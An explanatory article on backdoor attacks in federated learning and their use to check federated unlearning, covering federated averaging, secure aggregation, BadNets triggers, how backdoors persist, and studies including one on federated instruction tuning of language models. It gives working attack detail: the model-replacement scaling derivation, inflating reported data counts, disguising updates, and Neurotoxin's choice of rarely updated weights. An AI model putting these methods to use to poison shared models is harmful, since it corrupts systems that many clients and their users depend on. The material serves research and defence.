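# Backdoor attacks in federated learning and their use to test whether a client's influence has been removed

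## Federated averaging, backdoors and the removal of a client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold separately and do not pool. Each party, or client, trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a server, which combines them into a shared global model. The clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard phone keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" classifier among the early products that used it.

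Nobody outside a client can see its training data, so a malicious client can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen signal, in the global model. Researchers also plant backdoors to test whether a procedure has removed a client's influence from a trained model. Both uses depend on how the server combines the clients' updates.

### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server holds the global model, which is in effect a long list of numbers (the weights), written $w_t$. It chooses a set of clients and sends all of them the same $w_t$. Each client splits its own examples into small batches and, batch by batch, shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the model's error:

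$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $b$ is the batch, $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of error), $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data, client $k$ has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns it. The server then takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

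$S_t$ is the set of clients in the round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over all clients in $S_t$. A client with twice as much data therefore counts twice as much. The same rule can be written in terms of changes to the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_{t+1}^k - w_t)$$

The term in brackets is client $k$'s update. When clients hold equal amounts of data, each update is divided by the number of clients, so it enters the global model at a fifth of its size with five hospitals and at a hundredth with a hundred phones. This dilution is the first obstacle to planting a backdoor. One way around it is to enlarge the update before sending it, which is called model replacement. Little prevents this, because existing frameworks do not verify that a client has trained correctly, as Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018)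 point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*.

Averaging the weights of several neural networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The average of two models performed poorly if they had started from different random weights, but if they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model. In federated averaging, all clients start each round from the same weights, $w_t$. Letting clients take many steps before averaging reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a method that averages after every step.

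### Large and small federations

Large ("cross-device") federations behave quite differently from small ("cross-silo") ones. The typical figures below come from Avent and colleagues, and some give only the order of magnitude.

| | Large federation | Small federation |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | phones and other devices, up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 organisations |
| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | usually all of them |
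| Rounds in which one client takes part | probably one | potentially every one |
| Availability | only a fraction at any time; 5% or more drop out during a round | almost always available |
| Identity | the server cannot address a particular client | the server knows each client by name |

A large federation typically needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on small federations, mostly in healthcare and finance, and found that adoption remains limited. Every deployment they observed relied on one trusted coordinator, and the clients relied on contracts for much of their trust in one another. Participation is the difference that matters most for removal, because a phone has probably contributed to the model only once,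 while a hospital may have contributed in every round.

In both kinds of federation, the clients' data differ. A phone holds what one person types and photographs, which does not represent the population, and heavy users generate far more data than light ones. Statisticians call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Honest clients' models consequently drift away from the global model and from each other, so an unusual update is weak evidence of malice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that a server must accept such updates if it is to learn from diverse clients.

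### What secure aggregation hides

The server often cannot see individual updates. Keeping the raw data on the phone does not by itself keep it private, because an update can reveal it. In a common design for a next-word predictor, each word in the vocabulary has at least one weight whose gradient is non-zero only if the client typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the client typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) observed in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that the server does not need to read individual updates, because the averaging formula uses only sums over clients.

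Their protocol, secure aggregation, gives the server only the sums. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and agree on the mask 40. The server receives 43 and −35, which hide the original values, and adds them to get 8. The real protocol does this for each entry of the update and for every pair of clients, using modular arithmetic (numbers that wrap round, as on a clock) so that a masked value looks uniformly random. If a phone loses its connection before sending its update, the masks it shares with other clients don't cancel. Clients therefore distribute encrypted fragments of their secrets in advance, which the remaining clients can use to help the server reconstruct the missing masks. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients fail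 to finish.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that with secure aggregation, the server cannot detect that a sum includes a malicious model or identify who sent it. For the same reason, the server has no record of a particular client's contribution if the operator later wants to remove it. Not every federation uses such privacy techniques. One platform told Kuo and colleagues that its collaborations did not call for them.

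### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an attacker's chosen answer, the target label, when a trigger is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) defined the attack in *BadNets* for a setting without federation, in which a customer pays an outside firm to train a model. Their simplest trigger is a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an image of a handwritten digit, which is always dark in the original images. They added copies of training images with that pixel switched on and a false label, and trained the network on the mixture. They did this 90 times, once for each ordered pair of true digit and false digit. The trigger failed on at most 0.09% of test images. On images without the pixel, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, so a customer could not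 detect the backdoor by testing the model on ordinary images. When the trigger was a yellow square the size of a sticky note, a road-sign network classified about 90% of the stop signs that carried it as speed-limit signs.

A pixel-pattern backdoor requires the attacker to alter the image before the model classifies it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concentrated on semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a natural feature of the scene or the text. In one of their experiments, the malicious client labelled cars with racing stripes as birds. Anyone's unedited photograph of a striped car then triggers the backdoor. In text, the trigger can be the opening of a sentence, which the model continues with a word the attacker chose, such as a brand name.

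Two numbers describe the result. The backdoor success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label, leaving out those whose true label is the target:

$$\text{backdoor success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs, true label} \neq \text{target, that the model labels as the target}}{\text{triggered inputs, true label} \neq \text{target}}$$

Papers call the share of triggered images that a model assigns to the attacker's target class the attack success rate or backdoor accuracy. Leaving out images that already belong to that class matters because they can raise the score even when the attack fails. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to introduce a pixel-pattern backdoor by poisoning data alone, the attack failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are birds, the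 target class. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning*, used a 3 × 3 pixel trigger with "truck" as the target and left out images of trucks when they inserted it.

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs, without the trigger. A success rate means little without it, since a model that labels every input a bird has a success rate of 100%. This problem occurs in practice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had to mix in 20,000 ordinary images before their pixel-pattern model stopped labelling most inputs as birds. A success rate can also rest on very few distinct images. For the semantic backdoors on cars, they measured success on 1,000 images, but these were rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. The resulting percentage is therefore much less precise for striped cars in general than for those three cars.

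### Reasons for removing a client

Papers most often cite a legal reason for removing a client's influence. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", and UK law retains the article under the heading *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the grounds for erasure in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. They include unlawful processing and the withdrawal of consent where no other lawful basis remains. It is less settled how the right applies to a model trained on the data. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) write in their survey, *Federated Unlearning*, that it is unclear how federated learning can guarantee the right.

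The right to erasure also belongs to a person, whereas a client may be an institution such as a hospital. A phone usually has one owner, so that owner's erasure request amounts to a request to remove the client. A patient who asks a hospital for erasure wants only some of that client's records removed. Researchers therefore distinguish between sample unlearning (some of a client's examples), client unlearning (everything it contributed) and class unlearning (all examples with a given label, whoever holds them). Removing a whole hospital is more likely to follow from its decision to leave the consortium. Several people interviewed by Kuo and colleagues wanted guarantees that a client could opt out later without forcing the others to start again.

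The remaining reason to remove a client's influence is that the client was malicious. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), in *SoK*, another survey, note that the owner of a model trained on poisoned or backdoored data will want to remove that data's effect, whether or not anyone has asked for erasure. In this case the backdoor itself has to be removed, and the client that planted it is unlikely to help.

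### Why deleting the data is not enough

A departing client's data never left its own machines, and deleting it there does not change the global model, because what the model learned from the data is stored in its weights. Romandini and colleagues measured one client's influence by training a model with and without that client. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, with data spread evenly over the clients, accuracy on the client's own training images was 87.00% when it had taken part and 76.80% when it had not. Accuracy on unseen test images barely differed (78.72% against 79.37%). On a set of bird photographs, the gap on the client's own images was wider, at 99.50% against 68.00%. The model had therefore retained something specific to this client's images that ordinary testing would not have revealed.

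The server also cannot remove the client's influence by subtracting its old updates, even if it has kept them. Each round starts from the model that the previous round produced, so once the departing client has changed the global model, all the other clients compute different updates than they would have without it.

Waiting for the influence to fade is not reliable either. Romandini and colleagues simulated 500 clients, with 4% taking part in each round, and had one leave at round 50 of 100. The departed client's trace vanished within a few rounds when the clients' data were very different. When the data were alike, the model at the end of training still recognised that client's examples better than it should have. Although the experiment followed only one client, it is enough to rule out waiting as a general policy, particularly as the server cannot inspect the clients' data to see how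 alike they are.

### The retrained model and its substitutes

Federated unlearning is the attempt to change a trained global model so that it behaves as if a given client had never taken part. The standard for success is a model retrained from fresh weights without that client, which therefore contains none of the client's influence.

Retraining burdens the clients that stay, which gain nothing from it. Halimi and colleagues compared retraining with their own shortcut in a federation of five clients learning to read digits. To reach a clean accuracy of 98.13%, retraining required 453 megabytes of uploads and the shortcut required 167. At four bytes per weight, 453 megabytes is about 17 rounds for the four remaining clients, which any hospital could manage. But this was a small network on an easy task, and in other comparisons the shortcut reduced communication by a factor of up to 24. In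 a large federation of phones, training takes thousands of rounds, many of the original phones will no longer be available, and a new removal request may arrive before the retraining for the last one has finished.

Hence the distinction between exact and approximate unlearning. Training involves chance (the initial weights, the order of the batches, the choice of clients), so retraining twice gives two different models. The proper comparison is between probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same distribution as retrained ones, and retraining satisfies this by definition. It is approximate if the two distributions are merely close. A common way to say how close is (ε, δ) unlearning, which *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) describes as widely adopted because exact unlearning is so often infeasible. For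 every set $M$ of possible models, it requires

$$P(\text{unlearned model} \in M) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{retrained model} \in M) + \delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. At ε = δ = 0 the distributions coincide; larger values permit a larger difference.

In FedEraser, an approximate method that the survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) treats as a classical example, the server stores the clients' past updates and recalibrates them once a client asks to leave. Another approximate method, by Halimi and colleagues, avoids storing these updates. The departing client runs its training in reverse, raising the loss on its own data while keeping the weights near the average of the other clients' models. The remaining clients then repair the resulting model in a few ordinary rounds. *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient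 Conflict Mitigation* (2026) compares a further approximate method with nine existing ones.

Few of these methods come with a proof that covers the models people use in practice. Halimi and colleagues explain that certified guarantees are typically restricted to convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum, and that deep neural networks have non-convex losses. Anyone who removes a client from such a network therefore has to test the result by experiment, often by planting a backdoor through that client before it leaves and checking whether the trigger still works afterwards.

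## How one client plants a backdoor through averaging

A malicious client can apply the *BadNets* recipe to its own data, train as the server asks and return the result. This is a form of data poisoning, in which the client corrupts its data but otherwise follows the protocol. In model poisoning, a term that Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, the client also controls how it trains and what it sends. It can change its learning rate, make more passes over the data or alter the trained weights before returning them.

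Gu and colleagues needed only data poisoning to plant a backdoor, because the customer in their attack received the attacker's network directly. In federated learning, the server first averages that network with those of other clients. Whether the backdoor survives depends mainly on the attacking client's weight in the average and the number of rounds it joins. Both are typically much larger for a hospital than for a phone.

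### Dilution in a large federation

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a slightly more general form of the averaging rule. Let $n$ be the number of clients in the whole federation, all with equal amounts of data, and let $S_t$ be the $m$ clients that the server picks for round $t$. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{k \in S_t} (w_{t+1}^k - w_t)$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients, not training examples, and $\eta$ is the global learning rate, which sets how far the server moves the model in each round. (Earlier, $\eta$ stood for the step size of a client's local training, which is unrelated.) Setting $\eta = n/m$ gives the plain average of the $m$ returned models, and a smaller $\eta$ moves the model less.

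The attacker starts from the global model $w_t$, trains a backdoored model $X$ and returns it. With $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, the server divides the update $X - w_t$ by 100, so this update moves the global model 1% of the way from $w_t$ to $X$. The honest clients in the same round move it in other directions. If the server picks ten clients per round, the attacker waits ten rounds on average to be picked again. In a federation of millions of phones, the attacker will probably never be picked again.

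A network's output is not proportional to its weights, so moving 1% of the way to $X$ need not produce a backdoor success rate of 1%. In practice the effect is close to zero. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, simulated 100 clients, ten of them active in each round, and let one attacker take part once, after the global model had converged. They tried eight pixel triggers on four standard image datasets. When the attacker did not enlarge its update, the average success rate ranged from 0.07% on Tiny-ImageNet to 2.69% on Fashion-MNIST.

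Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that data poisoning in a single round also failed. They explain that averaging cancels most of the attacker's contribution and that the rest quickly disappears from the global model. Even when the server frequently picks the attacker, the attack progresses slowly. They add that the same attack succeeds immediately against an older kind of distributed training, in which the server applies each participant's update directly to the shared model.

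### Deriving model replacement

Model replacement undoes the dilution. The attacker wants the next global model to equal $X$. Write $\tilde{w}$ for the model it submits, and separate its update from those of the $m - 1$ honest clients:

$$X = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}(\tilde{w} - w_t) + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{\text{honest } k} (w_{t+1}^k - w_t)$$

Solving for $\tilde{w}$ gives

$$\tilde{w} = w_t + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest } k} (w_{t+1}^k - w_t)$$

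The attacker has $w_t$ and $X$, but it cannot see the honest updates in the last term. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that it can ignore them once training is nearly finished. By then the global model already fits the patterns that clients have in common, and what is left in each honest update reflects the peculiarities of one client's data. These leftovers point in different directions and nearly cancel when the server adds them up. Treating their sum as zero leaves

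$$\tilde{w} \approx w_t + \gamma\,(X - w_t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}$$

The attacker therefore trains $X$, subtracts the global model it started from, multiplies the difference by $n/\eta$ and adds the global model back. With $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, multiplying by 100 cancels the server's division by 100, and the global model moves all the way to $X$ in one round.

Under plain averaging $\eta = n/m$, so the factor $n/\eta$ is $m$, the number of clients in the round. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule for clients of unequal size. If a client has weight $p$ in the average and scales its update by $\gamma$, it moves the model by $p\gamma(X - w_t)$, so full replacement requires $\gamma = 1/p$. A hospital that holds a fifth of the data needs a factor of only 5. Several malicious clients in the same round can replace the model together, each using a smaller factor.

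A client can also gain weight in the average without changing its update. Federated averaging weights clients by the number of training examples they report, and Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that an attacker can overstate its number. Suppose ten clients hold 1,000 examples each and one of them reports 9,000. Its weight rises from 10% to 50%, while each honest client's weight falls to under 6%. Wu and colleagues excluded this kind of overstatement from their experiments by giving every client the same count.

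Since $X$ becomes the global model, it must also perform the ordinary task well, or clean accuracy collapses and the operator notices. The attacker therefore starts from $w_t$ and mixes triggered examples with ordinary ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used a lower learning rate for the attacker than for the honest clients, which keeps $X$ close to $w_t$. An attacker can also train its update so that it looks normal if the server inspects client updates.

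### When the factor is wrong or the honest updates do not cancel

Substituting a submission with an arbitrary factor $\gamma$ into the server's rule shows what happens when the conditions of the derivation do not hold:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\gamma\eta}{n}(X - w_t) + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{\text{honest } k} (w_{t+1}^k - w_t)$$

The factor $\gamma$ affects only the middle term. With $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, a factor of 10 moves the model a tenth of the way to $X$, and a factor of 50 moves it halfway. A factor of 200 moves it past $X$, to a point as far from $X$ as where it started. Data poisoning is the case $\gamma = 1$, which is why *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) treats it as a special case of model replacement.

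Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the factor in a word-prediction task where $n/\eta$ was 100. At a factor of 100, the backdoor's success rate in the next global model was 100%. Smaller factors still gave high success rates, and they help the attacker by keeping the submitted model closer to the current global model and better at the ordinary task. Factors well above 100 did not break the global model's clean accuracy. An attacker that does not know $n$ or $\eta$ therefore has room for error. It can also raise the factor from round to round and test the trigger on each new global model, but only if the server keeps selecting it.

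*Curse or Redemption?* reports a smaller benefit from scaling. Multiplying the weights by 5 or 10 raised the attack's success rate only slightly and lowered accuracy on the ordinary task. The unscaled attack presumably worked already, which would have left little room for improvement.

The last term of the equation does not depend on $\gamma$, so the attacker cannot remove it by changing $\gamma$. If the honest updates do not cancel, the global model becomes $X$ plus the honest clients' step. That step is small near convergence. Early in training, all the clients are still learning the same common patterns, so the step is large and can overwrite the weights that encode the backdoor.

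Wu and colleagues found that the honest updates did not cancel in their experiments, where all clients took part in every round. They replaced the theoretical factor, which equals the number of clients $N$ in their setting, with a tuned coefficient between 1 and $N$. The coefficient had to be higher when the clients' data were more alike, probably because similar data push the model in the same direction, so the honest updates add up and the attacker must scale its own update more to outweigh them. The derived factor is a good first guess, but finding the best value takes experiment.

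### The original experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks.

| | Image classification | Word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 photographs | one month of Reddit posts |
| Clients | 100 | 83,293 |
| Clients in one round | 10 | 100 |
| Global learning rate $\eta$ | 1 | 800 |
| Attacker's factor $\gamma$ | 100 | 100 |
| Backdoor | cars with a certain feature become "bird" | a trigger phrase brings up a chosen next word |

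The word-prediction setting is close to plain averaging. Its $\eta$ of 800 is about 83,293 divided by 100, so each of the 100 clients in a round has its update scaled to roughly a hundredth of its size. In the image task, plain averaging would have required $\eta = 10$, and the attacker would have had to multiply its update by 10. With the $\eta = 1$ actually used, ten identical updates would have moved the model by only a tenth of one update, so the attacker had to multiply by 100.

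For the image backdoors, the experimenters chose features already present in some CIFAR-10 photographs of cars: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) and a vertically striped wall behind the car (12). They held back three photographs of each kind for testing and gave the rest only to the attacker. Each batch of 64 images the attacker trained on included 20 backdoor images. The attacker made six passes over its data, compared with two for honest clients, and started at half their learning rate.

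For the text backdoors, each Reddit user was one client, with 247 posts on average. The attacker took ordinary sequences of words and replaced the end of each with the trigger phrase and the chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" followed by "delicious". The attacker computed the loss on that last word only, so training changed little else in the model.

#### One attacker in one round

In the single-shot experiment, the server picked the attacker once, after five ordinary rounds, and then continued for 95 more. The backdoor's success rate jumped to nearly 100% in both tasks immediately after the attack, and it stayed high for longer with some backdoors than with others. Accuracy on the ordinary task did not drop. The image result is again based on only three photographs per feature.

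A single update can also carry several backdoors. When the attacker trained on ten trigger phrases together, the global model reached at least 90% success on each right after the attack, and its ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%. However, the attacker's update was larger, which makes it easier to notice if the server can inspect it.

#### Attackers in many rounds

Bagdasaryan and colleagues then varied the share of clients that the attacker controlled and averaged the success rate over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with one client (1%) matched the success rate of data poisoning with twenty (20%). The single client takes part in about one round in ten, while the twenty supply two of the ten updates in a typical round.

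In word prediction, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of the clients, or about eight of 83,293, achieved an average backdoor success rate of 50%. The server picked 100 clients in each round, so it would pick one of the eight only about once in 100 rounds. For comparison, the model predicted ordinary words correctly at most 20% of the time.

The paper gives two figures for how many clients data poisoning needs to achieve an effect similar to model replacement on Reddit. The introduction gives 400 clients, or about 0.5%, while the results section gives 2.5%, or about 2,000. Model replacement needed a fiftieth as many clients if the first figure is right, or a 250th if the second is. Either ratio supports the conclusion that data poisoning alone is a poor strategy in a large federation.

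#### Later results

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the single-round attack with a factor of 100. The average success rate rose from 0.35% to 98.94% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 0.07% to 99.70% on Tiny-ImageNet. The size of the effect is convincing, but some of the reported details are questionable. Their figures for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are identical for all eight triggers, which looks like a copying error, and their own formula gives a far larger factor for the global learning rate they state (0.01).

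In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 clients that all took part in every round, and used a 3 × 3 pixel trigger. When the server trained one global model without any defence, one to three malicious clients were enough for a success rate of nearly 100%. Each honest client held images from only two of the ten classes. The malicious clients trained only on triggered images with the target label, so some of the measured success may come from a model that assigns that label too readily, whether or not the trigger is present.

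Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, doubt that model replacement is a realistic threat. They argue that an attacker typically needs privileged access to replace the global model without being caught, and they consider repeated unscaled poisoning more practical. In the original experiments, however, the attacker controlled only its own clients. The objection is strongest when the server inspects individual updates, because an update that is 100 times too large stands out. Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the updates.

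### Why a small federation needs no scaling

Now suppose that five hospitals with equal amounts of data take part in every round, and the server uses the plain average. One of them is malicious and returns the backdoored model $X$ each time. To isolate the effect of averaging, assume that the four honest hospitals return the global model exactly as they received it. In each round the global model then moves a fifth of the remaining distance to $X$. With $N$ clients, the share of the original gap that the attacker has closed after $T$ rounds is

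$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^T$$

| Clients, all in every round | Gap closed after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Rounds needed to close 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 89% | 11 |
| 10 | 10% | 41% | 65% | 22 |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 230 |

The malicious hospital could replace the global model with its backdoored one in a single round by scaling its update by 5. It doesn't need to, because it also takes part in later rounds, and training usually lasts long enough for its unscaled updates to accumulate. A phone that joins only once can't build up a backdoor this way.

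#### What the calculation leaves out

Honest clients change the model too, because they train it on their own data. Although none of that data carries the trigger, their updates can disturb the weights on which the backdoor relies. If each of the four honest hospitals moved the model a quarter of the way back towards a backdoor-free state in every round, the attacker's progress would stall halfway to $X$, where the honest updates cancel out the attacker's. How much real clients weaken the backdoor depends on the task and on how closely their data resemble the triggered examples.

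The calculation also assumes that the attacker reaches the same $X$ in every round. A real attacker retrains from the new global model each time, so $X$ changes. Xie and colleagues note that more local training steps in a round take the poisoned model farther from the one that honest training would have produced.

The table measures distance between the networks' weights, not the attack's success rate. A network that is 67% of the way to $X$ may respond to the trigger almost always or hardly ever. The table shows why persistence can make up for a small share of the average, but it cannot predict the result of an experiment.

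#### Training on the pooled data

The same process can also be explained without a fixed $X$. When all clients take part in every round, federated averaging approximately minimises the average loss over all their data, much as if the server had pooled the data, including the poisoned client's images, and trained on it. A *BadNets* attack works on pooled data when a minority of the images contain the trigger, so it can also work here.

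A minority of clients is enough because the honest clients hold no triggered images with correct labels. Their data doesn't directly contradict the false label, and a sufficiently flexible network can fit both kinds of example. Ordinary mislabelling is different, as *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) showed with ten clients learning to recognise sketches. When five of the clients relabelled their circles as donuts, the attack had no effect, because they held only 21.4% of all the circles and the rest were correctly labelled. When the same five clients instead added a pixel trigger to a fifth of their data, the model classified 31.27% of triggered test sketches as donuts.

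#### Experiments without scaling

Nguyen and colleagues tested persistence most directly. They included one attacker and nine honest clients in each of 200 rounds and did not scale the attacker's updates. The average success rate over the eight triggers was 99.38% on Fashion-MNIST, 97.18% on MNIST, 94.29% on Tiny-ImageNet and 85.86% on CIFAR-10. The same unscaled attack had succeeded less than 3% of the time when the attacker took part only once. On CIFAR-10, the success rate ranged from 74.06% to 91.04% depending on the trigger.

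A malicious client that takes part in every round can still effectively fail to plant a backdoor. Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested a single malicious client among their ten, all of which took part in each of 50 rounds. The client put the trigger on 20% of its own sketches. At the end, the model labelled 33 of 4,500 triggered test sketches (0.73%) as donuts. The base rate, which is the success rate for a model trained without the trigger, was 0.42%.

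Several features of this experiment worked against the attacker:

- The triggered sketches made up only 2.0% of all the training data in the federation.
- The clients did not train the whole network. They started from a model that was already accurate and adjusted only its last layer, 1.32% of the weights. The earlier layers, which turn an image into features, stayed frozen, so the attacker could use only features that the model already computed and could not create a detector for its trigger.
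- Training stopped after 50 rounds. In the runs with more malicious clients the success rate was still climbing at that point.

Even when all ten clients were malicious and triggered sketches made up 20% of the data, the success rate reached only 54.71%. The frozen layers therefore seem to have limited the attack at least as much as the small amount of poisoned data did.

Results for language models are similarly uneven. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studies federations that train a language model to follow instructions, using attacks that only poison the training data. When 10% of each affected client's data was poisoned, raising the share of affected clients from 10% to 40% increased the success rate from under 1% to over 60%. If the clients hold equal amounts of data, this raised the poisoned share of all training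 data from 1% to 4%. In another of the paper's experiments, poisoning just 2% of each affected client's data gave a success rate above 70%, so there is no single share of poisoned data above which attacks succeed and below which they fail.

Uneven data can also help the attacker, which is why *BadFU* (2025) relies on data poisoning. Small federations have few clients with very different data, so one client may hold most of the examples of a class. That client has far more influence over how the global model treats the class than its share of the total data suggests.

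#### The route that removal tests take

Most tests of federated unlearning plant a backdoor by poisoning data in a small federation, without scaling. Halimi and colleagues did so with five or ten equal clients, one of which had the trigger on 66% or 80% of its images. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) picks one of ten clients at random, adds triggers to its training data and flips the labels, for example from 1 to 6. *f-FUM* (2026) uses the same numbers of clients and percentages of corrupted data as Halimi and colleagues.

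These are large shares of poisoned images. Two-thirds of one client's images in a federation of five make up about 13% of all the training images, and 80% of one client's images in a federation of ten make up 8%, compared with the 2.0% that failed in the sketch experiment. Researchers can poison this many images because they play the malicious client themselves and don't need to hide.

Data poisoning also suits removal tests better than model replacement. The departing client follows the same protocol as everyone else, and its influence builds up over many rounds, as an honest hospital's would. Model replacement would concentrate that influence in one outsized update, which poses a different removal problem. However, a backdoor planted by data poisoning may never take hold, so the experimenter has to check that the trigger works before the client leaves. In the sketch federation with one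 malicious client, the backdoor's success rate was only 0.73% before any removal, so a removal procedure that did nothing would have appeared to work.

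## How long a planted backdoor survives

Once the malicious client stops taking part, the other clients' training gradually changes the global model's weights that encode the backdoor. In published experiments, some backdoors disappeared within a few dozen rounds, while others were still at nearly full strength when the experiment ended.

### How honest training overwrites a backdoor

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) explains how a backdoor fades using the example of a single weight. Suppose the backdoor works only if this weight stays at the high value the attacker gave it. If the ordinary task uses the same weight, honest clients may push it back down in any later round, so the chance that the backdoor is still intact shrinks as training continues. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an earlier task once its examples stop appearing.

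Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, tested which of the honest clients' images affect how long a backdoor lasts. At round 3,000, they used model replacement to plant a backdoor that made a CIFAR-10 model label cars in front of a vertically striped wall as birds. They then repeated the later training with certain images missing from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer without the other cars and faded sooner without the birds, while removing any other images made almost no difference. No honest client held a triggered image, but a car in front of a striped wall looks much like any other car, so training on correctly labeled ordinary cars also makes the model less likely to label the triggered ones as birds. Dai and Li suggest that honest bird images help preserve the backdoor because they reintroduce information it relies on.

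To compare attacks, researchers measure a backdoor's lifespan. If $t_0$ is the last round of the attack and $\kappa$ is a threshold, usually 50%, then

$$L(\kappa) = \max\{t : \text{backdoor success rate of } w_t > \kappa\} - t_0$$

This formula finds the last round above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula but describe it in words as the first round below the threshold, which is the same only if the success rate never recovers. In the image experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the success rate fell soon after the attack and then rose again without any further attack, so one low reading does not prove that a backdoor has gone. They explain that the attacker's low learning rate produced a backdoored model close to the old global model, and that most other models nearby did not contain the backdoor. Honest training first moved the global model to one of those, then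 often back to one with the backdoor.

### What governs the speed

How long a backdoor survives depends heavily on when in training it is planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same text backdoor, "pasta from Astoria is delicious", at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds, when honest updates are still large, disappeared quickly. Those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

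A rare trigger also helps a backdoor last. In the single-round attacks on word prediction, backdoors with a common trigger phrase ("like driving") or an uncommon final word ("Jeep") faded sooner, though even a backdoor with both worked for more than 20 rounds. About 94% of that model's weights were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text, so those for a rare trigger barely change. Among the image backdoors, the striped wall worked better than green cars, perhaps because green cars are more like the honest clients' photographs.

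Word frequency also affects how large an update the attacker needs. For the sentence "pasta from Astoria is delicious", the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" halved the length to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5.

Using more poisoned data can shorten a backdoor's life. When Dai and Li increased the share of poisoned images in the attacker's batches, the backdoor's average success rate and lifespan both fell. A model trained only on triggered cars never learns to tell them apart from ordinary cars, so later training on ordinary cars easily erases the backdoor.

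Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *BackFed*, a benchmark for attacks and defences, that a high global learning rate on the server helped the attacker plant a backdoor quickly, but the backdoor also faded quickly afterwards. At a rate of 0.1, where 1 means plain averaging, the backdoor took longer to plant and lasted longer. They recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise.

### Attacks designed to last

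Neurotoxin, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, places the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change. The attacker finds the small percentage of the global model's weights that changed most in the previous round, then trains on its poisoned data without changing those weights. This works because a few weights account for most of the size of an honest update.

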